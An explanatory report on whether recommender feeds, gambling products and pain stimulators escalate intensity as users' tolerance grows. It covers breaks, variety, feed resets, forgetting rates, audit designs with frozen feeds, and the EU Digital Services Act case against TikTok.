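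A personal limit is safer if it is based on something that doesn't change with use. A gambling limit could be based on what a person can afford to lose. Germany, for instance, lets people exceed its standard deposit limit if they show they have the money. A limit on a teenager's feed could be based on bedtime. Income and bedtime are little help in deciding how extreme a video should be, so a limit on intensity would need a different basis, such as evidence of harm at a given level.

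The two kinds of limit can also be combined. In Norway, players can set their own loss limit but cannot raise it above the operator's maximum. The personal limit can then suit the individual, while the fixed one caps how far it can rise.

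## Can rest, variety and forgetting bring intensity back down?

A fixed limit can stop intensity from rising, but bringing intensity back down takes a decay mechanism, which is anything that lowers the user's tolerance, the system's stored estimate of the user, or the intensity the system delivers. In one large trial, people who had cut back on social media for three weeks still used it less six weeks later. Many pain patients also regain relief after temporarily switching off their stimulators. But researchers have rarely checked whether a weaker stimulus satisfies people again after a break, which would be the clearest sign that tolerance has fallen.

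### Three things that need to fall together

In the small model, a user who has settled at an intensity of 20 has a tolerance of 10 and a felt effect of 10. Problems arise if only one of these three quantities falls.

| What falls | What stays high | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance, during a break | Stored estimate | The first session back is too strong |
| Stored estimate, after a reset | Tolerance | Intensity restarts at 10, and the user feels nothing |
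| Intensity, under a temporary cap | Stored estimate | Tolerance falls slowly under the cap, and the old intensity is too strong when the cap ends |

Resetting the intensity before the user's tolerance has fallen may be self-defeating. A user who feels nothing at the starting level has a reason to search for something stronger, and the system will learn from that search.

Even if all three fall together, the reduction won't last if the user goes back to the old routine, because a break lowers tolerance without changing how quickly it builds. After a two-week break, a system with a symmetric rule would resume at about 12, but intensity would be halfway back to 20 within another two weeks.

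### Breaks from social media

The American trial that tested voluntary phone limits also paid a randomly chosen group to use social media less. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports that these people earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their usual use of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and similar apps. During the three weeks of payments, they used the apps 56 minutes (39%) less per day than people who were not paid. The difference shrank to 19 minutes a day in the next three weeks and 12 minutes a day in the three weeks after that.

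About a third of the reduction in social media use persisted at first, and about a fifth later. There was no sign that people compensated by using it more afterward. This is strong evidence that using social media less now leads to using it less later, but not that tolerance fell. People may have just lost the habit of opening the apps, and the researchers recorded time spent but not enjoyment or the intensity of the content.

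The researchers fitted a model with a stock of past use, much like Becker and Murphy's. They estimated that about 30% of the stock remains after three weeks, a half-life of about 12 days. Participants learned about the payments three weeks in advance, so someone who planned ahead would have started cutting back early to make the paid weeks easier. Participants cut back early only about 12% as much as the model predicts for people who plan fully, even though they correctly predicted that the payments would have a lasting effect. People don't seem to take a break just because they know it will help.

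The effect of the voluntary time limits shrank slightly over the 12 weeks, which does not fit the model. If habits fade with less use, the effect should have grown. The trial also took place in 2020, and Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) caution in *Digital addiction* that short videos have become far more popular since then.

A smaller trial seems at first to contradict the lasting effect. In *Causal effects of social media use on self-esteem*, Maerevoet, Van de Casteele and colleagues (2025) asked 35 Belgian students to limit social media to 30 minutes a day for two weeks, while 32 others used it as usual.

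| Minutes of social media per day | Before | During the limit | Two weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited group | 84 | 20 | 80 |
| Comparison group | 80 | 81 | 103 |

The researchers conclude that use returned to its earlier level without exceeding it. But use in the comparison group rose by 23 minutes in the last two weeks, so the limited group ended about 27 minutes below where the same trend would have put it. The researchers tested changes within each group but not this difference, which could be due to chance in such a small trial. The limit did not clearly improve the students' mood, sleep or self-esteem.

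A similar trial had better results for mental health. Pieh et al. (2025) found that three weeks of reduced smartphone use improved depressive symptoms, stress, sleep and well-being by small to medium amounts. According to sportärztezeitung, a German sports medicine magazine, screen time then rose back to its original level.

Many breaks are also incomplete. In *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health*, 295 people completed a one-week break that cut their average use from 1.9 hours a day to 0.5. But 68% still used Instagram during the week, and 49% used Snapchat. If tolerance is partly specific to one kind of content, a person who gives up four apps but keeps the one they use most may lose very little of that tolerance.

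Future trials could also record what the feed offers on a user's first day back, which would show whether the system's stored estimate of the user's tolerance had fallen too.

### Forced breaks in gambling

Forced breaks in gambling usually last only minutes. That may be long enough to interrupt a losing streak, but it is probably too short for tolerance to fade. A very short break may even make people more eager to keep gambling. Alex Blaszczynski and his coworkers had 141 students play computer blackjack with no break, a three-minute break or an eight-minute break. The students with the longest break reported the strongest craving to keep playing. This fits opponent-process theory, although the students may just have been annoyed at the interruption.

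In Norway, Norsk Tipping introduced a 90-second break after an hour of continuous play on its gambling terminals. Michael Auer and his coworkers found no clear effect on how much players spent afterward. A later study of Norsk Tipping's online customers suggests that longer breaks work better, because players who had to stop for 15 minutes then chose to stay away longer than those who had to stop for 90 seconds.

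Self-exclusion, in which gamblers ban themselves for months, would give tolerance much more time to fade. The risk then comes when they return. An operator that offered returning customers bonuses based on their old stakes would discourage them from starting again at lower ones.

### Switching off a pain stimulator

Doctors sometimes try a "stimulation holiday" when a spinal cord stimulator stops relieving pain. Patil and colleagues describe a study of people who had lost relief from high-frequency stimulation and switched it off for an average of 17 days. Afterward, 57.5% of them got at least 50% pain relief, which lasted six months.

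This is encouraging, but the timing is odd if tolerance was the cause. In the small model, tolerance to a constant current builds toward its final level as fast as it fades during a break. If a 17-day break removed most of the tolerance, it should have returned within weeks of switching the device back on. Tolerance may fade faster than it builds, as it can in Peper's models, or some patients may have been recovering from a bad spell.

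Other schedules include rest from the start. In one study that Patil and colleagues review, people received 30 seconds of burst stimulation followed by 90 seconds without it, and then chose the longest pause that still controlled their pain. After six months, 45.8% were using pauses of 360 seconds. Because stimulation still lasted 30 seconds, their devices were on for about 8% of the time instead of 25%, cutting the dose by more than two-thirds. Pain did not get significantly worse.

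The result shows that many patients were receiving more stimulation than they needed. The study did not compare how relief faded over several years with and without pauses, so it is not evidence that pauses prevent tolerance. Patients might also do equally well on very little current if much of the relief is a placebo response.

### Varying the pulses

Switching to a different pulse pattern can also restore relief. According to Patil and colleagues, 81% of patients in one study who had lost relief from conventional stimulation got more than 50% relief after changing to 10,000 pulses a second. In MULTIWAVE, a randomized, double-blind trial, letting patients switch or combine patterns raised the number who responded by 25%.

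Neither result shows that variety counters habituation. Patients who can choose among several patterns are more likely to find one that suits them, even if they never habituate to any pattern. A better test would compare patients who switch patterns on a schedule with patients who stay on the one they like best.

*Exploratory evaluation of spinal cord stimulation with dynamic pulse patterns* (Zhu, Esteller and colleagues, 2024) tested 13 patients, each during a single clinic visit, with patterns in which the strength, width or timing of the pulses kept changing. Seven patients found the varied and steady patterns equally comfortable, four preferred a varied one and two preferred a steady one. In nine patients, a varied pattern gave the best overlap between the tingling and the painful area.

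That last figure is weaker than it looks, because the researchers ran 63 tests of varied patterns and only 19 of steady ones. If all patterns worked equally well, a varied one would still come out best in roughly three-quarters of patients, or about ten of the 13. Most varied patterns also needed 10 to 20% more current. Most of the researchers worked for Boston Scientific, which makes stimulators. They call the study exploratory, and a single visit could not have shown whether variety delays tolerance.

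### Breaking up runs of similar videos

Feeds can add variety by spacing similar items apart, which TikTok calls dispersion. In December 2021, the company said it was testing ways to avoid recommending series of similar videos on themes such as extreme dieting, sadness and breakups. It said some videos are acceptable individually but may cause problems when people see many of them. To space videos apart, a system has to identify a video's theme, check what the viewer has seen recently, and hold the video back if they have seen too many like it.

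The effect of a variety rule depends on how it is written. A rule against two sad videos in a row would still allow half of the feed to be sad, while a rule allowing at most two in any ten would cap the share at about 20%. It also depends on how themes are defined. If sadness and breakups count as separate themes, a feed could alternate between them without breaking the first rule, though the viewer might experience them as much the same.

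Spacing out sad videos also slows habituation, so each one may affect the viewer more than it would in a long run of them. This reduces the need for stronger videos to get a reaction, but it also means dispersion protects a vulnerable viewer mainly by showing them fewer sad videos. In Amnesty International's 2025 tests, sad videos still made up as much as half of the feed, so dispersion did not keep them from being concentrated on the test accounts.

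### Resetting the feed

TikTok introduced a tool to refresh the For You feed in 2023, and Instagram began testing one to reset recommendations the following year. These tools are meant to clear the platform's stored estimate of the user's preferences, but they don't change the user's tastes, habits or tolerance.

Few researchers have published tests of these reset tools, but experiments with new accounts suggest how soon the old pattern could return. The TikTok bots run by Baumann and colleagues usually reached a concentrated feed within 200 videos, or about an hour and a half. A user who resets the feed and then watches the same things as before could have a concentrated feed again in an evening, though it may take longer because real users respond less consistently than bots.

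Smaller controls have had mixed results. In 2022, Mozilla studied more than 20,000 YouTube users who had installed a browser extension. Removing a video from the watch history prevented 29% of similar unwanted recommendations, and the "Not interested" button prevented only 11%. Researchers at the University of Michigan found that the same button removed 88% of unwanted recommendations from the home page, but they used artificial accounts that had each watched a single topic and then rejected every recommendation on it. Few people are that thorough, so Mozilla's figures are probably a better guide to what users experience.

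### How fast should a system forget?

A system can also forget gradually, by giving recent behavior more weight than old behavior. With exponential weighting, the weight halves over a fixed period, the half-life. If the half-life is seven days, viewing from today has a weight of 1, viewing from a week ago 0.5, and viewing from four weeks ago about 0.06.

Suppose someone watched videos of intensity 8 for years, then switched to intensity 4. After four weeks, a system with a seven-day half-life would estimate their taste at about 4.3, while one with a 28-day half-life would still estimate it at 6. The shorter half-life lets the feed become milder sooner after the user's viewing does.

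If the user takes a complete break, however, a weighted average does not fall, because there is no new viewing and the weights on all the old viewing shrink by the same proportion. Someone who leaves at 8 returns to an estimate of 8, whatever the half-life. To prevent this, the designer has to make the estimate drift back toward a default while the user is away. With a default of 3 and a half-life of seven days, four weeks away would lower the estimate from 8 to about 3.3. Ideally, the estimate would drift as fast as the user's tolerance fades, which a company would have to measure.

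Faster forgetting can also make a system adjust to the latest spike in intensity, such as one evening at 9 by someone who usually watches at 3.

| Half-life | Estimate before | After one evening at 9 | After a second evening at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1 day | 3 | 6 | 7.5 |

The system with the one-day half-life forgot the mild history almost as soon as the user did something different. If the user goes back to choosing videos at 3, the estimate will soon fall again. But if they watch whatever the feed offers, the system will offer videos at 7.5, record that they watched them, and keep offering videos at that level.

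Designers need to test downward adjustment separately from upward adjustment. They could have a scripted account move from mild to intense videos and back, and time how long the feed takes to follow in each direction. They should also test an account that accepts everything it is offered. However short the half-life of old evidence, the estimate of that account's tolerance won't fall, because all the new evidence confirms it. The system has to offer milder videos occasionally to test whether the user would be happy with them.

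### Working out a safe frequency

Regular rest can do more than a single break. In the small model, using a product every other day gives tolerance two days to fade between sessions, so δ rises from 0.10 to 0.19. For the user with α = 0.12, *k* falls from 1.2 to about 0.63, and intensity levels off at about 27 instead of running away. This assumes the user doesn't make up for the missed days with longer sessions.

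Henry, Pedersen and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral Posology*, propose a way to calculate how often a person can safely repeat a behavior. Posology is the study of drug doses, and they apply its methods to activities such as using social media. Their model is based on opponent-process theory. Each use sets off a pleasant reaction, driven by a signal that halves about every 35 minutes, and an unpleasant one, driven by a signal that takes almost three hours to halve. If uses come close together, the unpleasant signal builds up. With *b* as the level of that signal, the strength of the unpleasant reaction is:

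*b*²/(*c*² + *b*²)

Here *c* is the signal level at which the reaction reaches half its maximum. At *c* = 3, a signal of 1 produces a reaction of 0.10 and a signal of 2 produces 0.31. Doubling the signal triples the reaction, which is why a behavior can improve mood when done occasionally and worsen it when done often.

The simulation covers many frequencies of the behavior and adds up its effect on mood over almost three days. The safe limit is the frequency at which the total falls to zero. The variable *c* represents how guilty the person feels about the behavior, and a lower value means more guilt and a stronger unpleasant reaction.

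| Value of *c* | Safe limit |
|---|---|
| 3.6 | About six times a day |
| 3.0 | About four times a day |
| 2.4 | About once a day |
| 1.8 | No safe frequency |

Halving this number turns a limit of six times a day into a ban. The researchers acknowledge they chose the values arbitrarily, loosely imitating how the brain releases and clears dopamine, so these limits are not advice for real people.

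In their later HALO proposal, Henry and colleagues suggest using such limits to regulate AI systems. A system would keep a database of behaviors, each with its own settings, and would estimate the settings for a new behavior from similar ones or get them from a person. Their example is an AI that makes paperclips for an office. They decided that the office needed about one an hour, then adjusted *c* until the simulation gave that as the best rate, so the result was the answer they had put in. For a feed or a chatbot, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the settings would have to come from data.

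Henry and colleagues propose collecting those data by asking people about their mood several times a day on their phones, then fitting the model to the answers and the times of use. Researchers would also need to assign people different frequencies of use at random, because people may use an app more when they already feel low. Each person might need their own settings.

Even with good data, the method would have two gaps. First, it holds the strength of each use constant, so it could set a safe number of sessions while the content became more extreme. Second, its settings stay the same however long the behavior continues. The simulations produce what the researchers call apparent tolerance, but only because mood sinks as unpleasant reactions pile up. To imitate a user whose reactions had changed with repeated use, the researchers altered the settings by hand, making the pleasant reaction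 shorter and the unpleasant one longer. If real use has that effect, a limit that was safe in the first month could be too high by the sixth, and researchers would have to keep measuring and lower it over time.

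## How can an auditor tell whether a system is escalating?

To establish that a system follows a user's rising tolerance, an auditor has to show that intensity rises for the same person, that the system's adaptation causes the rise, and that the system is adapting to a fading response. Audits with scripted accounts have mostly looked for whether a theme takes up a growing share of the content shown, which isn't enough to establish the first claim. The best test would be a company experiment that compares an adaptive feed with a frozen one for several months, with a break near the end. European law already gives regulators and researchers access to some of the data they would need, but the main case so far concerns repetition, not intensity.

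### Which method can show what?

Following the same people over time shows that the average intensity hasn't risen just because users who prefer mild content have left. Comparing an adaptive system with one that doesn't adapt separates the system's influence from the user's own choices, such as searching for stronger material. Measuring users' responses helps distinguish rising tolerance from a fixed taste that the system is still learning.

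| Method | Does intensity rise for one user? | Does adaptation cause the rise? | Is the system following a fading response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted accounts | Can show this for an artificial user | Can show this with comparison accounts | Only if the script makes responses fade |
| Counterfactual bots | Can show this for a replayed user | Can show this over a short period | Cannot show this |
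| Donated data | Can show this for real users | Cannot show this | Weak evidence at best |
| Company experiment with a frozen feed | Can show this for real users | Can show this | Only if the experiment also varies what the system knows about responses |

### Scripted accounts

An auditor can control what a scripted account does and for how long, but can't use it to test for tolerance unless someone programs the account to habituate.

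An auditor could do this with three groups of accounts that all watch stunt videos:

- Steady accounts watch every stunt video to the end.
- Fixed-taste accounts watch dangerous stunts to the end and skip mild ones from the first day.
- Fading accounts watch everything to the end at first, then stop sooner and sooner at any level of danger they have seen often. A stronger video or a few days' rest restores their interest.

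If the feed only learns tastes, intensity should rise for the fixed-taste accounts and then level off. If it follows tolerance, intensity should keep rising for the fading accounts as their response to each new level weakens. A feed might also respond to fading by switching to cooking videos, which would be rotation. The test would show how the feed treats someone whose responses fade in this way, but not whether real people's responses fade like this.

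Each automated account also has to recognize the right videos within seconds. Pecher and colleagues tested their language model on 350 videos they had labeled by hand. It identified the four polarizing topics with 95 to 98% accuracy and the stance with 90 to 100%. TikTok banned none of their accounts. The researchers used only a small number of bots because bots add views and likes to the videos they watch.

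### Replaying a real person's history

Hosseinmardi and colleagues point out that when a scripted account follows a feed's suggestions and ends up watching extreme videos, this does not show that the feed made the viewing more extreme, because a similar person who ignored the suggestions might have watched equally extreme videos. To make the comparison, they use counterfactual bots that all start with the same real person's viewing history. One bot then continues with the videos that person watched, while the others follow YouTube's recommendations.

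YouTube may recommend different videos to two accounts with identical histories, so the researchers repeated most runs. Only 1.12% of the histories they had were mainly far-right. A random sample of 125 would have included one or two such histories, but the researchers used 93.

This method can miss slow escalation because a person's history already includes the effects of earlier recommendations. If a year of YouTube recommendations had given someone a taste for extreme videos, the bot that replayed their history would reproduce that taste as if it were the person's own, and the recommender might look moderate by comparison. The experiment can measure what recommendations add over the next 60 videos, but not how much earlier ones shaped the person's starting taste. The replaying bot also can't respond to anything, because it follows a fixed list of videos.

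### Donated data

People in the EU can request a copy of their personal data from a platform and give it to researchers. Donated records can cover months or years, and the people who donate them may really have become tolerant. But viewing records often leave out recommendations that the person ignored, and they can't show what the person would have watched on a different feed.

Missing videos can also hide a rise. Suppose someone watched 100 videos last month, 90 with an intensity of 4 and ten with an intensity of 9. The average was 4.5. If the platform has since removed the ten strongest for breaking its rules, researchers can only rate the other 90, and they get an average of 4. People who are embarrassed by their viewing may also be less likely to donate their data.

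### Company experiments

A company can randomly assign some users to a frozen feed, which still offers new videos but never updates its first-day estimate of each person's taste. Outsiders can more easily study a non-personalized feed, because the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer one. But turning off personalization also makes the feed less relevant, so people may use it differently for reasons unrelated to escalation.

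A frozen feed may bore people, and the most bored may leave. The users who remain would then be those whose responses had faded least, so the auditor has to track everyone who leaves.

Companies already withhold features from some users to measure their effects. Reddick (2026), in *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*, reports that TikTok withheld from about 10% of its users changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Stanciuc (2026), in *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows*, puts the group at 15 million people in the United States. The group included a 16-year-old who killed himself in February 2022. According to an internal review, he had viewed more than 7,500 videos in the two weeks before his death, and 73% had themes of sadness or personal struggles.

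The review shows a very high dose and a very high share of sad videos. To find out whether the videos also became more intense, a reviewer would need to know their order and rate the intensity of each. Two US senators accuse TikTok of withholding a safeguard to learn how it would affect the company's finances. Withholding a safeguard from children without consent isn't justified, even though a control group can be the best way to test whether it works. An experiment with a frozen feed is easier to defend because it can leave every safeguard on for everyone and stop only further adaptation.

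The company also chooses what an experiment measures. In *Measuring Risk* (2026), Chapman and Steinberg of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy center, review documents from US lawsuits. One suggests that TikTok would accept a 5% drop in time spent from its screen-time tools. Another suggests that Meta allowed changes to its ranking algorithm to worsen safety by up to 0.24% for teenagers, compared with 0.1% for users in general. If 100 successive changes each worsened safety for teenagers by the full 0.24%, every change would pass its test, but the safety measure would end up 27% worse. Comparison with a feed kept frozen throughout would reveal the total. Most of the documents released so far support the plaintiffs' arguments, and the companies say they have not had a full opportunity to respond.

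### A worked audit

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a video app escalates the stunt videos it shows, and the company agrees to an experiment. The auditor recruits 900 adults who already watch such videos and consent to take part. The company randomly assigns 300 to the normal adaptive feed and 300 to a frozen feed.

The other 300 get a masked feed. It adapts as usual, but when a person starts to lose interest in stunts of a given strength, the company gives the system that person's first-week responses to similar videos in place of the current ones. If intensity rises just as much on the masked feed, the system is not reacting to fading interest. It may have learned from other users that stronger videos do well.

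Everyone uses the app for 60 days, stops for 14, then returns for 14. The auditor needs to measure both the videos and the people throughout.

**Rating the videos.** Human raters can watch two stunts and choose the more intense one, which is easier than giving each a score out of ten. A statistical model then turns many of these choices into a scale. Several people should judge each pair, because raters often disagree. In the audit by Xue and colleagues, three people labeled 100 TikTok videos as harmful or not. Their agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.45, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

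Raters can habituate too, so someone who has just watched 300 dangerous stunts may find the next one tame. If raters saw the videos in the same order as the participants did, their fading reactions could hide a real rise in intensity. The auditor should shuffle the videos and repeat a few to check whether the raters' judgments drift. A language model could rate the remaining videos after passing a test against human judgments, and that test should include plenty of extreme videos.

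To measure responses, an auditor can show participants reference videos of the same kind and known strength every few days and ask how exciting they were. If reported excitement falls while strength stays the same, the response has faded. The videos should be new each time, so that participants don't tire of a particular clip.

The small model, with α = 0.08, δ = 0.10 and one session a day, predicts these results:

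| | Frozen feed | Adaptive feed with a symmetric rule | Adaptive feed with a ratchet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity at the start | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Intensity after 60 days | 10 | 38 | 38 |
| Felt effect after 60 days | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Intensity on the first day back | 10 | 16 | 38 |
| Felt effect on the first day back | 8 | 10 | 32 |

The felt effect fades on the frozen feed and recovers with rest, while stronger videos keep it at 10 on the adaptive feed. Together with a flat line on the masked feed, this would be strong evidence that the system follows tolerance. If the system were learning a fixed taste for dangerous stunts, people on the frozen feed would find the mild ones dull from the start, and a break would not help.

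The last row also shows a risk to participants, since someone returning to a ratchet would get about three times the usual effect. The auditor can avoid this by having the company generate the first day's recommendations without showing them to participants. Raters can measure the intensity of those recommendations, and participants can then return to milder videos.

### Slope, plateau, break and spread

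The auditor should calculate three measures for each person and a fourth across people. The slope is how much intensity rises per session. The plateau is the level at which the rise stops, if it does. The response to the break is how far tolerance falls and the intensity at which the feed restarts. The spread is how much the first three measures differ between people.

Spread matters because an average can hide a minority whose feeds escalate. Suppose intensity rises by 3 points for ten users and falls by 0.2 points for the other 90. The average rises by only 0.12 points, which looks negligible. Real data can be similarly uneven. Among accounts registered as age 13 in the audit by Xue and colleagues, a language model rated about 2% of the median account's videos as harmful, but 25% of the worst-affected account's.

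The frozen feed shows how much variation to expect without adaptation. Suppose 15 out of 300 people on it have a slope above some value. If 36 out of 300 people on the adaptive feed have slopes above the same value, chance probably doesn't explain the difference, even if the two averages are close.

### Why two weeks is too short

An auditor can detect a rise long before they can tell whether it will stop. With α = 0.08 and δ = 0.10, intensity settles at 50 and tolerance at 40. After 15 steps, tolerance has reached about 10.5, or 26% of its final level. In a four-day audit, it would reach only about 8% of that level.

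The table compares this user with two others whose tolerance builds at the same rate but fades more slowly.

| Steps | Intensity at δ = 0.10 (plateau at 50) | Intensity at δ = 0.08 (steady rise) | Intensity at δ = 0.07 (accelerating rise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20.5 | 22.0 | 22.9 |
| 30 | 28 | 34 | 38 |
| 60 | 38 | 58 | 75 |
| 100 | 45 | 90 | 146 |

At 15 steps, the curve that will level off is only 1.5 points below a straight line, and small errors in the ratings could easily hide the difference. By 60 steps, the three cases are far apart. The model's rates are invented, so an auditor can't use these numbers to decide how long a real audit should last. But Pecher and colleagues also think measuring long-term drift would take much longer than their 15 days, perhaps months.

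A break can provide an earlier estimate. The initial slope gives α, and the fall in tolerance during the break gives δ. If the first user took 14 days off after step 15, tolerance would fall from 10.5 to 2.4, which implies that δ is 0.10 and *k* is 0.8. But a one-point error in either direction in the auditor's reading on the day of return could put the estimate of *k* anywhere from about 0.6 to just over 1, so the auditor could not tell a modest plateau from runaway. Averaging over many people would reduce random errors, but it would not help if people consistently overstated how exciting they found the first video after two weeks away.

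### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Four of its duties are relevant here:

- Under Article 34, these platforms must assess their systemic risks every year, including risks to minors and to mental health. They have to consider how the design of their recommender systems affects those risks.
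- Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find.
- Article 37 requires an independent audit every year, at the company's expense.
- Article 40 requires them to give regulators and qualifying researchers access to data.

The University of Luxembourg's *TikTok under the DSA* (2026) explains that platforms must address risks from the design of their services as well as remove illegal content. A feed could therefore break the law even if every video on it were legal. The law firm Slaughter and May objects that neither the Digital Services Act nor official guidance clearly defines the risks that companies have to assess. It notes that addictive design appears only in the recitals, the introductory text that has no formal legal force. The objection is fair, since the Act doesn't specify how many sad videos in a row are too many.

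Companies published their first risk assessments and outside audits in late 2024 (Scott, 2025, *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*). Chapman and Steinberg found that the assessments from the first two years described many safety features but gave no measures of how well those features worked. An independent audit based on the same information would also lack those measures.

Researchers can get data in two ways. Article 40(12) covers publicly accessible data, and Pecher and colleagues argue that it also permits researchers to run bots that a platform's terms of service forbid, as long as the research concerns systemic risks. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have also been able to apply for internal data. That month, the European Commission announced preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok over researchers' access to data, bringing the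 number of platforms with such findings to four (EU Reporter, 2025).

A duty to share existing data does not oblige a company to run a new experiment, but a regulator could seek one as part of a settlement. According to the law firm Schjødt's *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny*, the Commission closed another part of its TikTok investigation, on advertising transparency, by accepting binding commitments from the company.

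### The Commission's finding on TikTok's "rabbit holes"

On November 6, 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the Act in both its risk assessment and its safeguards. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes the problem as a feed that recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. TikTok can examine and challenge the evidence. If the Commission confirms the findings, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

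The European Commission listed TikTok's risk reports, internal data, published research and expert interviews among its evidence for its February finding on addictive design. In November, officials also described their own tests. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that they analyzed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They focused on videos that were legal and followed TikTok's rules, and one official said they had enough information without access to the exact algorithm.

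The Commission concluded that TikTok's efforts to space out similar videos are ineffective, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. It wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly ask for and less on signals such as viewing time. This could make it harder for the feed to follow a user's rising tolerance, because a drop in viewing time would have less effect on what it shows, though users could still ask for stronger videos.

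In a statement quoted in AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026), TikTok calls the Commission's claims "fundamentally inaccurate" and says they distort how its platform works. It also says it has a strong record of protecting users and gives them direct control over what they see.

Outsiders can't yet judge who is right because the Commission keeps its specific test methods secret so that platforms can't game them. That is a good reason to hide the test accounts, but the Commission could still publish how it classified the videos and how often its raters agreed. The public findings also concern the share of similar videos and do not establish that the videos became more extreme or that TikTok responded to users' tolerance.

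### What TikTok's risk report measures

In its 2025 risk report, TikTok calls long runs of similar videos "Concentrated Content" and accepts that they can harm users even when each video follows its rules. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, criticizes how the company assessed this risk. TikTok gave a single set of ratings to all "Online Engagement Risks", a category that also includes extended use and social comparison. It rated the category medium-high before safeguards and medium afterward, so a reader cannot tell whether the safeguards reduced repetition or something else in the category.

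TikTok also doesn't state how much repetition it allows. It says only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". Without a stated threshold, nobody outside the company can check whether the feed repeats more than TikTok allows. The Commission has not made the threshold much clearer. One official spoke only of chains of "hundreds or even thousands" of similar videos.

The figures in the report measure other things. Chapman and Steinberg quote two of them:

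- Between the third quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, TikTok removed 20,766 videos under its suicide and self-harm policy and 57,325 under its dangerous challenges policy, following user reports.
- By March 2025, 2,619,937 users in the EU had filtered out hashtags or keywords.

Isola objects that the removal figure doesn't cover videos that follow the rules, which are the ones TikTok tries to space out. The number of people using filters is no better a measure of success, because it could rise if the filters became easier to find or if more people were seeing videos they wanted to avoid. Neither figure shows how many sad videos a user saw in a row, or whether those videos became more intense.

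### What a company should log

A regulator that wants to detect escalation should ask for records of exposure over time. For a sample of users, the company should log:

- every item it showed, in order, with the time, theme, intensity score and version of the recommender
- the user's response, including skips, requests to see less, and occasional answers to a later question about whether they were glad to have seen the item
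- the score the system would give each of a fixed set of reference items, from mild to extreme, if it were choosing for that user
- searches and follows, which help separate the user's own choices from the system's
- breaks, resets, limits reached and closed accounts
- any experiment the user was part of

An auditor could use the reference scores to track changes in the system's stored estimate without interpreting the algorithm. If a user's scores for extreme items climb for two months and are just as high after a two-week break, the system is probably acting as a ratchet.

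Much of this is realistic because companies already keep detailed records. Documents cited by Chapman and Steinberg show that TikTok tracks time spent by age group, including the heaviest tenth of teenage users. Meta has looked for signs of problematic use, such as late-night sessions without engagement. Auditors should oversample heavy users, because a random sample could contain too few of them to study.

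These logs would be sensitive, especially for someone who watches videos about self-harm. The company should replace names with codes, let auditors analyze the data only on a secure system, and delete it after a fixed period. It should also keep the intensity scores and survey answers out of the recommender, which could otherwise use them to track users' rising tolerance more accurately.

The company could then publish figures that measure the risk directly. TikTok, for instance, could report how many 13- to 17-year-olds had feeds with more than 30% sad videos for seven days in a row, how intense those videos were, and whether the numbers fell after each change to its safeguards.
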